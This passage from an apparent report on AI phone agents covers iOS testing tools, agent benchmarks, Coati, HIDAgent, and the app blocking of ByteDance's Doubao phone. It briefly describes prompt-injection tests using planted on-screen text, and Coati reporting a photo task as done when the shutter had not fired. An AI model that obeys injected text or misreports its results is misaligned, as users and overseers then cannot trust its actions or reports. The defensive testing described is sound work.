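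An ordinary test follows a script and ends, so it doesn't suit an agent. WebDriverAgent instead runs as a test that waits for instructions. Appium's *The XCUITest Driver for iOS* describes it as a server on the iPhone that lets outside software use XCTest's functions. Facebook managed the project, and Appium's developers contributed heavily to it.

For the flight errand, a program on the Mac would request the current screen from WebDriverAgent over a cable or Wi-Fi. WebDriverAgent would get the element tree from XCTest and return it as text. The AI model would find the airline's email in that text and choose to open it. The Mac would then send the tap command, XCTest would perform the tap, and the program would request the new screen. The agent loop runs on the computer, so the iPhone needs no software that can interpret the task.

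### What goes wrong on a real phone

Appium's developers list several limits that matter little in a test laboratory but would bother anyone using an agent on their own phone. Appium's *Troubleshooting* notes that on iOS 15 and later, a physical iPhone displays "Automation Running", with an instruction to hold both volume buttons to stop, for as long as WebDriverAgent is active. Anyone holding the phone can therefore see that other software is in control, but the message doesn't appear in screenshots, so it doesn't cover anything the agent needs to see.

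The phone also requires a passcode or Touch ID at the start of every new session. Appium's workaround is to turn the passcode off, which is reasonable for a test phone in a locked room but not for one that holds someone's email.

Connections are unreliable too. After many failures, an iPhone may refuse new connections until someone restarts it. If testmanagerd crashes, a command that should be nearly instant can take an extra minute or more. The software also turns off auto-correction and predictive text in the phone's settings, which the owner would presumably notice when they next wrote a message.

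Permission pop-ups belong to the iPhone's system software rather than to the open app, so a command meant for the app may not reach them. Appium can be set to accept all such alerts automatically, which is convenient in a test but risky on a personal phone.

Visually impaired people, who might benefit most from a phone agent, may be unable to use one over this route. In *VoiceOver is interrupted/disabled when running XCUITest (WDA)*, a developer researching assistance for them reported that connecting WebDriverAgent interrupted VoiceOver or turned it off. This happened whether the software read the accessibility tree, took a screenshot or tapped. Sometimes VoiceOver's focus jumped around, and sometimes it couldn't read the new screen at all. The developer asked whether Apple had made the two mutually exclusive. Someone replied that this "doesn't sound right," suggested a possible bug and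 asked for a formal report.

This is one developer's account, so it doesn't show how many phones have the problem. XCUIAutomation's documentation now includes a class for VoiceOver, which suggests that Apple intends the two to work together in some way. If the report is accurate, a blind user would have to go without their screen reader while the agent worked, and would miss the "Automation Running" notice unless someone read it to them.

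### Agents that use the testing route

Midscene's *iOS Automation Support* describes a tool that controls an iPhone using WebDriverAgent and an AI model that interprets images. Developers can write instructions in ordinary language. In one demonstration, the instruction is to open Twitter and like the latest post from a particular account.

ios-agent starts with the element tree instead. Its maintainers found that WebDriverAgent's full description of a list with 200 rows takes up about 37,000 tokens, the word fragments in which AI models process text. An agent that read this much after every tap would soon fill the model's working memory. ios-agent therefore reduces each screen to a short list of elements, such as a back button and a switch that is off. On one real app, it cut the tree from 251 nodes to 12. The model refers to an element by its number in the list, and if the screen moves,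 the software finds the same element again before tapping.

In 39 runs of 13 tasks on simulators, the agent succeeded every time. It needed 14% more actions than a human-written script for the same tasks. Together, the runs took under seven minutes and cost $1.50. Physical phones were slower. Turning on bold text took 48.6 seconds on an iPhone connected over Wi-Fi, but a few seconds on a simulator. For web pages inside apps, and for apps that draw their own screens, the agent has to use a screenshot instead.

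An agent on this route can act in the user's real accounts, so ios-agent's maintainers added restrictions. The agent must ask before it presses buttons such as Send, Pay or Delete, or does anything that reaches another person, and the software refuses these actions if nobody is there to answer. The software also hides card numbers and email addresses from the model, and types passwords without showing them to it. The maintainers warn that asking for approval isn't a defense against prompt injection, in which someone places text on a screen so that the agent will treat it as an instruction. In tests with planted instructions, the agent obeyed none of them in 12 attempts. That is encouraging, but 12 attempts are too few to establish that it is safe. Apple's framework supplies none of these protections, so a different tool could leave them all out.

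Apple has also begun to build similar abilities into its own developer tools. At its developer conference in June 2026, it announced that Xcode's coding assistant could interact with simulated devices (MacRumors, *Apple Unveils Xcode and Foundation Models Framework Improvements*, 2026). Lemeden's *What's New in Xcode 27 MCP Bridge* (2026) describes the tools that the test version offered to outside coding agents, which had grown in number from 21 to 48. One tool sends taps, swipes and text to a simulator or a physical device, then returns a screenshot and a description of the elements on the screen. This covers the whole agent loop apart from the model, and Apple provides it so that an agent can check the app it has just written.

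People can also control a real iPhone directly from a Mac. Apple's *Get the most out of Device Hub* (2026) introduced an app, included with Xcode 27, that shows the phone's live screen on the Mac and lets the user click and scroll on it. Device Hub isn't an AI agent. Apple's *Interacting with your app in Device Hub* describes some protective limits: the session stops if someone opens the Phone or FaceTime app, and lower-priority apps such as Voice Memos may record only silence during a session.

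### Why it can't become an App Store product

This route suits developers and laboratories because they already have Macs and can keep phones for testing. Researchers running a benchmark such as iOSWorld, which tests agents on iPhone tasks, also want to repeat each task many times under the same conditions. Testing software is designed to do this.

A company that wanted to sell a phone agent through the App Store would be stopped before Apple's reviewers considered whether agents are acceptable. Apple lists XCUIAutomation as available in Xcode, not in any version of iOS, so iPhone apps may not use it. It also works only inside a test runner started from a computer. A paid developer account wouldn't change either restriction.

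Trying to reach the hidden functions would break Apple's rule that apps use only public interfaces. In a 2017 rejection notice, which a developer posted in Unity's *iOS Replay Kit using inappropriate non public APIs*, Apple warned that the developer could lose their account and all their apps if they continued to use or conceal non-public interfaces. Relying on such functions is also risky because Apple can change them without notice. When Xcode 27 replaced the old Simulator app with Device Hub, several automation tools that relied on private interfaces stopped working properly. ios-agent's automation, which uses only XCTest's public interface, kept working.

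A company could instead sell a program for the Mac and leave customers to prepare their own iPhones. Each customer would need a Mac and would have to turn on Developer Mode and, if they used a free account, sign the test program again every week. The agent would work only while the phone could reach the Mac. Some enthusiasts may accept these requirements, but most people who want help with a flight number won't.

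### Security or a reserved advantage

Apple justifies its restrictions by arguing that people shouldn't have to judge whether an app is safe enough to control their phone. Its *Intro to app security for iOS and iPadOS* contrasts the iPhone with platforms that let users install unsigned apps from websites. Outside the EU, all iPhone apps must come from the App Store, where Apple identifies the developers and puts their apps through automated and human review. Apple gives a similar reason for Developer Mode, which is meant to stop people from accidentally installing harmful software and to keep attackers from using testing functions.

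Android's history supports this argument. FluBot's victims only had to switch on one accessibility service. To get comparable access through XCTest, a criminal would have to persuade an iPhone's owner to pair the phone with a computer, restart it in Developer Mode, enter the passcode and install a signed test program. The phone would then display a notice that automation was running. Apple also made its security case to the EU in 2026.

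Critics answer that the same rules reserve capable assistance for Apple. VoiceOver and Voice Control can read other companies' apps and act in them, but a rival can't offer an improved version of either, even to a user who asks for one. It also can't build a comparable general assistant. The rules block an app with a modest purpose and careful limits just as they block spyware.

A developer in Argentina described an app of the latter kind in September 2026, in *Is there a supported way to read on-screen text*. Rideshare drivers there have about three seconds to accept a trip, and often accept trips that lose them money after fuel and car costs. The app would read the fare and distance from the driver's screen and show what the trip would earn per hour. It would process everything on the phone, discard the image immediately, store no passenger data and never press a button. On Android the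 developer could build this with MediaProjection. For the iPhone, someone suggested in reply looking at the on-screen awareness in Siri, Apple's assistant, or filing a feature request, and added, "Don't let that get your hopes up though."

The critics are right that Apple could technically allow more, since XCTest already reads and operates other apps on ordinary iPhones. But this doesn't show that Apple could safely offer the same access to everyone. Many of the requirements that make the testing route secure, including the computer and the weekly signing, also make it impractical. A consumer product could still keep the passcode at the start of each session, the notice that stays on the screen and the buttons that stop the agent at any time. A permission with these protections would be safer than Android's accessibility permission, which doesn't require a passcode for each session. It would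 still be less safe than having no such permission, because it would expose whatever was on the screen and a persuasive scammer might still get a victim to enter the passcode.

For now, Apple makes that decision, even for developers who want to compete with its own assistant, Siri. Members of its developer program can request access to more iPhone features through a form described in Apple's *Interoperability requests*, where the company says it wants to preserve the user experience and protect privacy and security "at every step."

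## From 2023: research agents, and what each kind of access is worth to them

In 2023, AI models that interpret both images and text became good enough to choose the next tap from a picture of a phone's screen, and researchers soon began building phone agents around them. The researchers used their own equipment, so they could give an agent any access they liked, including kinds that no consumer could grant. Their experiments are now the best evidence of how much an agent gains from reading the accessibility tree, and how much it loses when it has to work as an ordinary app.

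### Phone operation becomes a research field

AppAgent, from late 2023, was one of the first such agents. It learned to use an app by trying it out or following a person's demonstration, wrote notes on what the buttons did, and consulted those notes when it received a task. Mobile-Agent, from early 2024, worked from screenshots and used separate tools to find the text and icons in them.

At first each team chose its own apps and tasks, so nobody could say which agent was better. *AndroidWorld* (2024), a benchmark from Google's researchers, gave them a common test of 116 tasks in 20 apps. The tasks include taking a photo, making a playlist and finding the next meeting with a particular person. After each attempt, software checks the state of the app instead of relying on the agent's report. The first agent tested completed 30.6% of the tasks, while people completed about 80%.

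AndroidWorld runs on an emulator, a program that imitates an Android phone on a computer. Researchers can reset an emulator before every task and run many copies at once, and a message an agent sends there by mistake doesn't reach a real person. Most researchers controlled the emulator or a test phone through adb, so they didn't have to write an app. According to Ying and colleagues, most phone agents still run on a separate computer in this way. Such an agent receives only what the connection sends back, so it can miss small changes on the screen after it acts.

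### The AndroidWorld record

Favreau, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?*, were the first to score 100% on AndroidWorld, in February 2026. They found that a single agent tended to fail when different kinds of reasoning built up in its working memory, when text it typed silently failed to appear, or when it got stuck repeating an action. They divided the work among six specialized agents and added a fix for each problem. By October, the top seven entries on the public leaderboard scored between 97.4% and 100%, so AndroidWorld can no longer distinguish the best agents from one another.

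MobileWorld, a newer benchmark, has longer tasks that more often involve several apps. The highest MobileWorld score in *Trace2World* (2026) is 82.1%, by Qwen-UI-Agent-27B, on 117 tasks limited to 50 steps each.

These leaderboards don't show whether an agent should work from images or from the tree. In AndroidWorld's first experiments, adding screenshots to a text description of the screen helped on some tasks but generally didn't raise the success rate. Models have since become much better at reading images. Cen and colleagues list ten agents with their AndroidWorld scores. The four that use both screenshots and the tree scored 76.7% to 84.5%, and the six that use only screenshots scored 65.9% to 75.0%. But the agents also use different AI models, which may explain the difference. Some of the near-perfect entries in October also used only screenshots. A fair comparison has to give the same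 model the same tasks with and without the tree.

### The same models with and without the tree

Jang, Woodside and colleagues made this comparison on a simulated iPhone in *iOSWorld* (June 2026). They built 26 apps that resemble well-known ones for banking, messaging, travel, food delivery and other uses, and filled them with the data of one fictional user, Jordan Avery of San Francisco. The data is consistent across apps, so when Jordan orders from Chipotle, the bank app shows the charge and the mail app has the receipt.

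The benchmark has 133 tasks:

- 27 single-app tasks, such as reserving a table at a named restaurant.
- 60 multi-app tasks, which involve two to eight apps. In one, the agent must find the latest Chipotle order, the matching charge and the receipt, then write down any difference in price.
- 46 memory and personalization tasks, in which the agent must work out something that no app states. For example, it may have to infer Jordan's usual commute from past rides and then book that ride.

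Each model attempted every task twice, with a limit of 50 steps. In one setting it received only screenshots, and in the other it also received a cleaned-up accessibility tree of up to 200 elements, with their names, values and positions. A smaller AI model judged whether each attempt succeeded, and it agreed with human reviewers on 89% of the 128 attempts they checked.

| Model | Screenshots only, all tasks | With the tree, all tasks | With the tree, multi-app tasks |
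|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 26.3% | 51.9% | 36.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 28.6% | 46.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.3% | 39.8% | 26.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 27.8% | 28.6% | 18.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 26.3% | 15.8% | 1.7% |
| Qwen3.5 35B-A3B | 12.8% | 10.5% | 0.0% |

Opus gained the most from the tree, almost 26 percentage points, and had the highest overall score, 52%. It improved most on memory tasks, from 9% to 54%. Sonnet did best on single-app tasks, at 93%. No model completed more than 37% of the multi-app tasks, the category the flight errand belongs to.

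In one task, the agent had to order food and then post an update in a work chat. With screenshots alone, Opus reached the checkout, spent its remaining steps trying to hit a small payment control, and never opened the chat app. With the tree, it finished in 22 steps. Such misses were common. After about one tap in ten, Opus tapped again very close to the same spot, which suggests the first tap had missed.

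Jang and colleagues also credit an extra command that opens an app directly, so the agent doesn't have to find its icon. The command can't explain Opus's gain, because their list of actions shows that the Claude and GPT models didn't have it. Gemini had it and used it often, but improved by less than one point. Opus more likely benefited from the information in the tree, such as exact positions to copy when tapping and labels too small to read in a screenshot.

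With the tree, the five commercial models ran out of steps in about half of their failed attempts. Opus had completed only 17% of the memory tasks by step 30, so a higher limit might have raised its score further. Newer models would probably also do better.

### Why smaller models did not gain

The tree added about 3,100 tokens to each step. Jang and colleagues suggest that this was more than the smaller models could handle, and the attempts they describe fit that explanation. GPT-5.4 Mini completed 35 tasks from screenshots alone but failed 22 of them when it also had the tree. For example, it booked a restaurant in 24 steps with screenshots alone, but with the tree it went around the filter menus for 30 steps and eventually lost track of the task.

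Qwen3.5, the open model, often got stuck repeating itself. Asked to set an alarm for 6:45, it made the same swipe on the time picker 38 times in a row. Loops like this accounted for about half of its failures with the tree.

The same model, Qwen3.5, did much better when Jang and colleagues gave it declared functions for each app, such as one to log a meal and another to send money. With the same tasks and step limit, its success rate rose from 12.8% to 24.8%. A small model may therefore benefit more from a simpler way to act than from a fuller description of the screen. This matters for privacy because small models are the most likely to run on the phone itself.

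On a real iPhone, outside software can get the tree only through XCTest, which requires a Mac. Jang and colleagues therefore treat the results with the tree as an upper bound and the screenshot results, 29% at best, as what a consumer's agent could achieve. Even the screenshot results overstate what an agent from the App Store could do, because such an agent can't tap in other apps.

### What missing labels do

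The apps in iOSWorld were in one respect easier to read than real ones, because Jang and colleagues asked for accessibility identifiers when they had the apps built. Many real developers leave out the descriptions that an accessibility tree depends on.

*Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) measures how often screen elements lack a description they need in Rico (2017) and AndroidControl (2024), two large collections of Android screens that researchers use to train and test agents. The parts it analyzes contain more than 17 million elements in total. It counts an element as needing a description if the element shows no text and is either an image or something the user can operate. Only 17.7% of such elements in Rico had one, compared with 57.3% in AndroidControl.

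The two collections cover different kinds of apps, so this doesn't prove that developers have improved. The figures also slightly understate how well the apps were labeled, because some images are decorative and need no description. But in AndroidControl, 37% of the icons that a user can tap had no description, and such icons nearly always need one.

Controls for entering data, including text fields, checkboxes and switches, had the fewest descriptions. Even in AndroidControl, only 27% had one, or 31% counting the gray hint text that some fields display. An agent that enters the wrong value or flips the wrong switch can do real damage.

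To an agent that uses only the tree, the bottom of a poorly labeled messaging screen might look like this:

```
Text field  (no description)  actions: focus, set text
Button      (no description)  actions: click
Button      (no description)  actions: click
```

A person looking at the same screen sees a microphone and a paper plane, and knows which one sends the message. The agent has the location of both buttons and can press them, but without a screenshot showing the icons, it has to guess what each button does.

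Agents may also look better in tests than they would on a real phone. AndroidControl contains recordings of people carrying out tasks, and 70% of the icons they tapped had descriptions, compared with 61% of the other icons on the same screens. This is partly because people spent more time on well-labeled screens, but they also tended to tap the better-labeled icons on a given screen. In a benchmark based on such recordings, agents therefore have to press buttons that are easier than average to identify. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich recommend reporting success separately for labeled and unlabeled targets. They did not run any agents, so the size of the effect on success is unknown.

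Screenshots can only partly fill the gap. Ying and colleagues asked a fast AI model to list everything it could see on 14 screens, many of them drawn by the app itself with no useful tree. The model found about half the elements, and it gave a position accurate enough to hit the element for only 26% of the total. Adding text recognition raised this to 32%. Finding a single button is easier than listing a whole screen, and the best models now succeed at it about 95% of the time on a standard test.

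### An agent installed as an ordinary app

Ying and colleagues' agent, Coati, shows what is possible with access that a consumer can grant. It reads and operates other apps through its accessibility service, with no computer attached. Using a relatively small model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, it completed an average of 86.5% of AndroidWorld's 116 tasks over three trials, and 95 of the tasks in every trial.

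They also ran three other agents with the same model on the same emulator, and the results were far below their developers' published results. Artemis, Google's agent, completed 77.6% of the tasks with only accessibility access, compared with more than 99% according to KOCPC's *Google open-sources ARTEMIS* (2026). Midscene completed 59.1%, compared with the published 93.1%, and FinalRun completed 59.9%.

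Ying and colleagues explain the drop in two ways. First, they enforced AndroidWorld's official limits, which allow about ten steps for a simple task. The other agents normally plan for up to about 120 steps, and most of their failures came from running out of steps, not from wrong decisions. Second, some of the published successes bypassed the screen. The agents controlled apps through adb, or wrote directly into apps' private databases, which requires full control of the operating system. An app on a consumer's phone can't do this, so Ying and colleagues gave no credit for tasks completed that way. Under these rules, Artemis did no better with adb than without it, scoring 76.5% in a single trial.

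The comparison isn't entirely neutral, because Ying and colleagues were testing their own agent against competitors designed for looser limits. They also had to change Midscene's reasoning setting because Google's interface for the model rejected the default. Still, the large drops show that a published AndroidWorld score depends heavily on how many steps an agent may take and what it may access.

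Several of Coati's faults came from the way Android treats accessibility services. The worst involved its overlay, a small panel on top of other apps that shows the agent's progress and lets the user stop it. Android marks everything underneath a touchable window as invisible to the user, so when Coati read the tree of one screen with the panel showing, it got only 2 of the 63 elements. Ying and colleagues fixed this by letting touches pass through the panel while Coati reads the screen, which raised the count to 62.

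Some taps also failed. Some lists ignore gestures from an accessibility service, which lack the information about their source that a finger's touch carries. If a tap leaves the screen unchanged, Coati now has Android click the element instead. One app, just after opening, ignored any press of 50 milliseconds or longer, so Coati's taps last 20 milliseconds. In two of three trials, the camera's shutter button didn't respond to Coati. The agent reported success anyway, because a viewfinder looks the same before and after a photo.

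On a real phone running Android 16, Coati completed all 27 runs of nine tasks, taking an average of 105 seconds per task. In a separate emulator test of everyday tasks, such as setting an alarm or turning on the dark theme, its median time was 39 seconds, compared with 64 seconds without a feature that hands easy steps to a faster model. Most people could set an alarm faster themselves, so an agent this slow is more useful for tedious work. In one test, it took about a minute to hide every sold item in a list of 40, and a user could do something else meanwhile.

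Google Play's current rules restrict this kind of autonomous use, so Ying and colleagues distribute Coati as source code that people install themselves.

### Screen capture with a keyboard and mouse

iPhone owners can't install anything like Coati, but they can plug in a keyboard, a mouse and a display. Bigham (2026), in *HIDAgent*, used this to build an agent that needs no software on the phone. In his system, from February 2026, an adapter captures the phone's video output and passes it to a computer. An AI model chooses an action, and a $4 microcontroller sends it to the phone as if it came from an ordinary keyboard and mouse. The parts cost less than $30 in total.

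On an iPhone, the owner has to turn on two accessibility settings, AssistiveTouch and Full Keyboard Access. The agent can open any app by typing its name into the phone's search. On Android, the owner accepts a prompt to share the screen. Neither setup requires developer settings.

This method gives the agent only pixels, so it lacks the information a tree would provide. Aiming is also awkward, because a mouse reports how far it has moved, not where it is, and phones speed up the pointer during large movements. HIDAgent therefore pushes the pointer into the top-left corner, moves it a known distance and compares screenshots to see where it landed. It then breaks each long movement into steps of 10 pixels. It also must pause for about a tenth of a second between some commands, because the devices mishandled input that arrived faster than a person could produce it. Bigham writes that these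 pauses cause no noticeable delay, but he doesn't report how long whole tasks took.

He also reports no success rates. In informal tests on phones and desktop computers, the agents completed some steps of the tasks he gave them. They had more trouble on Android, where they had to look for an app's icon because there was no keyboard shortcut to search for it. He sometimes had to remind them which device they were using. HIDAgent shows that an outside agent can operate an ordinary iPhone, but not that it can do so reliably. The closest estimate of its reliability is the 20% to 29% success rate that the larger models in iOSWorld achieved from screenshots, though they had clean images and precise taps.

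### How far the scores carry over

On Android, relying on the accessibility permission reduces an agent's performance less than the gap between research tools and consumer apps might suggest. With accessibility access alone, Coati beat the 80% that people scored on AndroidWorld. It fell short of the 100% record, but it also had fewer steps and a smaller model than the record holder, so its access may explain little of the difference.

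But AndroidWorld is easier for agents than a person's own phone. It has no shopping apps or workplace messengers, and its apps don't block agents. A banking app that blocks screenshots and marks its screens as sensitive would give Coati nothing to read.

Each AndroidWorld task also starts from a clean state, whereas a real phone may have a half-written message or an unexpected pop-up on the screen. In *AndroidFlux*, Lim, Jang and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents recover from mistakes. They took 80 AndroidWorld attempts in which an agent had made a mistake, restored the phone to the moment just after it, and let other agents take over. FinalRun completed 66% of these tasks from a clean start but 44% after the mistake. MobileRun, which reassesses the screen and plans again, fell from 79% to 68%. The effect varied, and a few models even did slightly better after the mistake than from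 a clean start, so a high score on ordinary tasks is only a rough guide to how well an agent recovers.

The scores hardly apply to consumers' iPhones. The 52% in iOSWorld depended on a testing tool, and even the scores from screenshots required an agent that could tap. For now, a consumer who wants an outside agent to find a flight number on their iPhone and send it to their partner has to connect the phone to a computer.

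## December 2025: a phone with a built-in agent, and the apps that blocked it

In December 2025, the Chinese manufacturer ZTE gave an AI agent access that no downloaded app can get. The agent was Doubao, a leading Chinese assistant made by ByteDance, the company that created TikTok. ZTE and ByteDance's phone, the Nubia M153, let Doubao read the screen and press buttons in other companies' apps. Within days, WeChat was logging out some of the phone's owners.

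The phone went on sale on December 1 for 3,499 yuan (about $495), at first only to developers and people in the industry, according to Yicai Global's *WeChat, Some Chinese Banking Apps Block Access to ByteDance's New AI Agent*. Owners could ask it aloud to make a booking, place an order, reply to a message or track packages across several shopping apps. According to a commentary on the business site Huxiu, *Doubao Is Making Its "Horcruxes"* (2026), the first batch of about 30,000 phones sold out, and some resellers asked for around 10,000 yuan.

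ByteDance needed a phone maker because the sandbox kept the ordinary Doubao app out of other apps. According to the same commentary, the large manufacturers had their own AI models and would accept Doubao only as a component, without access to the core of the system. They also had a large user base to protect. According to Caixin Global's *ByteDance Riles Smartphone Ecosystem With AI Pitch* (2025), the assistants of China's six largest phone makers had 535 million users by September 2025, compared with 287 million for separate AI apps. Nubia, a small ZTE brand, had much less to lose by giving Doubao deeper access.

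### Permissions from the phone's maker

Doubao acted through a permission named INJECT_EVENTS. This permission lets software insert taps, swipes and key presses into the operating system, so an AI assistant can operate any app as a person would (Sun, 2025). Android normally reserves it for software that carries the system's own digital certificate, which the phone's maker controls. Volcengine, ByteDance's own cloud business, warns on its developer page *Using the InjectInputEvent Method in Android* that ordinary apps can't get this permission by default. It suggests using an accessibility service instead, which needs only the user's consent.

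Doubao used the CAPTURE_SECURE_VIDEO_OUTPUT permission to see the screen, according to an Android developer's post, *On the Doubao Assistant's Highly Sensitive Permission*. Software with this permission can create a virtual display that Android treats as secure. That display can show windows that developers have protected with FLAG_SECURE, which appear blank in an ordinary recording. Having the permission doesn't prove that Doubao looked at any particular banking screen.

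| | Accessibility service | Doubao's privileged permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Who can get the access | Any Android developer | Software that the phone's maker approves |
| What Android asks of the user | To switch the service on in the settings and confirm a warning | Nothing |
| What the agent sees | The accessibility tree, and screenshots of unprotected windows | Images of the screen, potentially including protected windows |
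| How it presses a button | Through Android's accessibility functions | With touches inserted into the system's normal input |

GeekPark's *The First AI Phone, "Refused" by Half the Internet* (2026) notes that the privileged route also let Doubao work in the background while the owner did something else, whereas an ordinary accessibility tool has to occupy the screen. The newer accessibilityDataSensitive attribute wouldn't stop such an agent from reading a screen, because it restricts accessibility services, not screen images.

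ByteDance answered privacy complaints on December 3. According to the summaries on DoNews' *Doubao Phone Assistant* page, the company said the assistant could use its high-risk permissions only with the user's authorization and did not store what was on the screen. It said the user had to start any simulated tapping and could interrupt it. It also said the assistant didn't act in the user's place, presumably meaning in sensitive steps such as payments, since the product's purpose was to act for the user.

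Users had to rely on ByteDance and ZTE to keep these assurances. Android grants a permission of this type when the software is installed, so any later request for the user's agreement comes from the companies' own software, which they can change. A promise not to store screen contents also doesn't rule out sending them off the phone. According to the Huxiu commentary, Pony Ma, the head of WeChat's owner Tencent, publicly questioned whether it was safe to send users' screens to the cloud.

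### WeChat, Alibaba and the banks

WeChat was the first big app to cause problems. In early December, M153 owners reported that it closed unexpectedly or logged them out when Doubao operated it. WeChat denied taking any specific action and suggested that the users had triggered its existing security controls.

Pandaily's *Doubao AI Phone Faces App Compatibility Issues Following Launch* (2025) reported that by December 6 several apps owned by Alibaba were also blocking logins: the shopping app Taobao, its fast-delivery service, the secondhand marketplace Idle Fish and the ticket seller Damai. Other apps repeatedly asked users to prove they were human. Singapore Polytechnic's *Why ByteDance's AI Phone Hit a Wall* (2025) also mentions prompts from the payment app Alipay and attributes the warnings to the way Doubao imitated human touches. Several banking apps restricted the phone too.

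It is hard to tell how much of the blocking was deliberate. Apps such as WeChat already have controls to detect automated behavior, because spammers and fraudsters use it. A program that taps through someone's conversations could trigger those controls without anyone at Tencent deciding to block Doubao. But so many companies restricted the phone within a few days that some of them probably did so deliberately.

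ByteDance gave way on December 5. It announced limits on three uses:

- **Rewards.** Many Chinese apps give points or small payments for daily activity, which an agent could collect automatically. Tech Edition (2025) reported that ByteDance would stop the phone from claiming incentives intended for human users.
- **Finance.** Doubao would no longer operate banking and payment apps.
- **Games.** ByteDance restricted it in some games, where automated play could give its owner an unfair advantage.

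The company also said it wanted to agree on rules with app makers. In February 2026 it responded to reports of a security flaw in the assistant. It said that competitors were exaggerating the risk, that nobody had sent it a proper report of the flaw, and that it had strengthened the phone's protection.

### A way for developers to refuse

ByteDance released a consumer version of the assistant on September 14, 2026. The first phone with it, the Nubia NaviX Ultra, went on sale two days later, starting at 5,999 yuan. The assistant's ability to operate other apps was now a beta feature, and app developers could refuse it under a set of rules called the Screen Automation Execution Protocol (SAEP).

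Developers can forbid all automation or only certain kinds, such as screenshots, simulated input or changes to content, according to ifeng Tech's *Doubao Phone Assistant Introduces a GUI Cooperation Protocol* (2026). They can also set different rules for different pages. For the first 30 days, Doubao would operate only the phone's own apps, ByteDance's apps, and apps whose developers had explicitly agreed.

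This caution annoyed ByteDance's earliest customers. For *The Doubao Phone Hits the Brakes First*, Yan (2026) spoke to M153 owners who were used to having Doubao hail taxis and order food. From September 14, it could no longer do either, this time because ByteDance itself had switched the feature off, not because the apps had blocked it.

After the 30 days, ByteDance planned to open other apps to Doubao gradually, starting with those it considered less risky, unless their developers had refused. A second Huxiu commentary, *The Doubao Phone Gives Everyone a 30-Day Cooling-Off Period* (2026), compared this to a neighbor who comes in if you don't lock your door. It also pointed out that the new phone still had the INJECT_EVENTS permission, so Doubao stayed out of an app only because ByteDance respected the developer's refusal.

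Apps do have a technical defense, although the commentary says they have none. They can't stop the phone's maker from inserting a tap, but they can end the user's session, as they did in December. An app may have done so again on September 24, when NaviX Ultra owners were logged out of Tencent's game Honor of Kings. ByteDance said Doubao hadn't operated Tencent's games. The cause was still unconfirmed three weeks later, according to Yicai Global's *WeChat, Taobao, Honor of Kings Among 151 Apps to Reject Doubao Phone* (2026).

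When the notice period ended on October 14, ByteDance published the list of refusals. The first version named 153 apps, and updates later that day brought the total to 155, according to GeekPark, though some news reports counted 151. China Ningbo Net's *155 Apps Refused the Doubao Phone* (2026) gives this breakdown of the longest version:

| Owner or affiliated group | Apps | Examples |
|---|---|---|
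| Tencent | 66 | WeChat, QQ, Honor of Kings |
| Alibaba | 23 | Taobao, Alipay, the Amap navigation app |
| Kuaishou | 14 | Kuaishou's video apps |
| Meituan | 11 | Meituan's delivery and local services |
| Ezviz | 7 | Home security |
| Others | 34 | DeepSeek, Kimi, Pinduoduo, several banks, the three big phone networks |

People can still use all of these apps by hand. But if someone asked Doubao to find a flight number in an email and send it to their partner on WeChat, it could find the number but not send it. Developers can refuse at any time, and ByteDance says it will act on each refusal within three working days. The list of refusals is updated every Wednesday.

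### Is the user's permission enough?

Chinese lawyers use the term "double authorization" for the disputed requirement that an agent get permission from both the user and the app. ByteDance's first phone relied only on the user's permission. SAEP lets developers refuse permission, but they have to do so actively.

ByteDance's list doesn't include the developers' reasons, but Lü (2026), in *151 Apps Refuse the Doubao Phone Assistant*, suggests reasons that vary by type of app. Messaging companies have to protect private conversations. Shops have to know that an order is genuine, and who is responsible if an agent buys the wrong thing or requests a refund. Banks must verify who is moving money, and game companies must keep out cheating software. Some companies can also cite a contract, such as Tencent's rules for its games, which forbid unauthorized outside software.

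The banks' argument is the most convincing. To a bank, Doubao's taps can look much like those of malware. If a bank let them through, criminals would try to imitate them, which would put others at risk as well as the user who gave Doubao permission.

SMU's *Why ByteDance's AI Phone Hit a Wall* quotes Pradeep Reddy Varakantham, a computer scientist at Singapore Management University, who warned that agents would also threaten apps' advertising revenue by reducing the time people spend in them. For example, an agent placing someone's usual dinner order can skip the promoted restaurants that the person would otherwise scroll past. Varakantham also objected that ZTE had granted the access without app developers' consent, and asked who would be responsible for an agent's mistakes. He suggested that app developers could charge for an interface or share revenue with agents.

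*Will Apps Shut Your AI Assistant Out?* (Ning, 2026) reports that two lawyers, Jiang Guoqiang and Mei Zhen, argued at a Fudan University seminar that commercial interest was the real reason for blocking agents and that security was often just the public explanation. The October list gives their argument some support, because DeepSeek and Kimi are chatbots that compete with Doubao, and the risk of a fraudulent purchase doesn't explain their refusal well. Tencent had also protected WeChat from rivals before. In 2020, it blocked links from Alibaba's and ByteDance's workplace apps, according to Caixin Global.

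ByteDance also has commercial interests. During the 30 days when most apps were off-limits, Doubao could still operate ByteDance's video app Douyin and its workplace app Feishu, and Doubao had its own shopping feature. If people start their errands by asking Doubao, ByteDance gains influence over which shop or restaurant gets the order.

The legal case for relying on the user's permission starts from the idea that an agent is a tool. Zhai Wei, a competition lawyer at East China University of Political Science and Law, told the seminar that an agent expresses the user's will when it fetches their data or carries out their task. He also cited people's legal right to move their personal data between services. Qu Ran, of the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences, argued that consumers have a right to choose how they compare products, including with an AI agent. A US appeals court had recently treated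 a shopping agent as its user's tool in a dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity.

Most of the speakers agreed that apps shouldn't demand a second authorization for everyday errands, though an extra check was reasonable for payments and other sensitive matters. They had more trouble deciding which matters were sensitive enough to need one. Li Shigang, a Fudan law professor, warned that people disagree widely about what counts as a major personal or property interest, so a vague exception could make transactions less certain. Chi Cheng, a practicing lawyer, said that getting around an app's restrictions isn't always illegal, but that a user's wish isn't always enough to make it legitimate. He would let agents book tickets and look up information, but have people confirm or carry out riskier actions themselves.

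The argument from delegation is persuasive when the task concerns only the user, such as checking a delivery. It is weaker when the agent reads a WeChat conversation, because the user's friends haven't agreed to let it see their messages. But WeChat hasn't asked the friends either, so blocking the agent may protect them without reflecting what they want.

### What Chinese standards and regulators require

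Two standards from the China Software Industry Association, a trade body, take opposite positions on double authorization. *Security Requirements for Accessibility of Mobile Internet Services* (2025), published in April, eight months before the phone came out, says an agent should get authorization from the third-party app and then from the user before it carries out a task in that app. It says the operating system shouldn't use its privileges to get an app's data or operate its functions before the app agrees. It also says accessibility permissions should serve only disabled people and others who need special assistance, and that a phone shouldn't come with them switched on for an agent.

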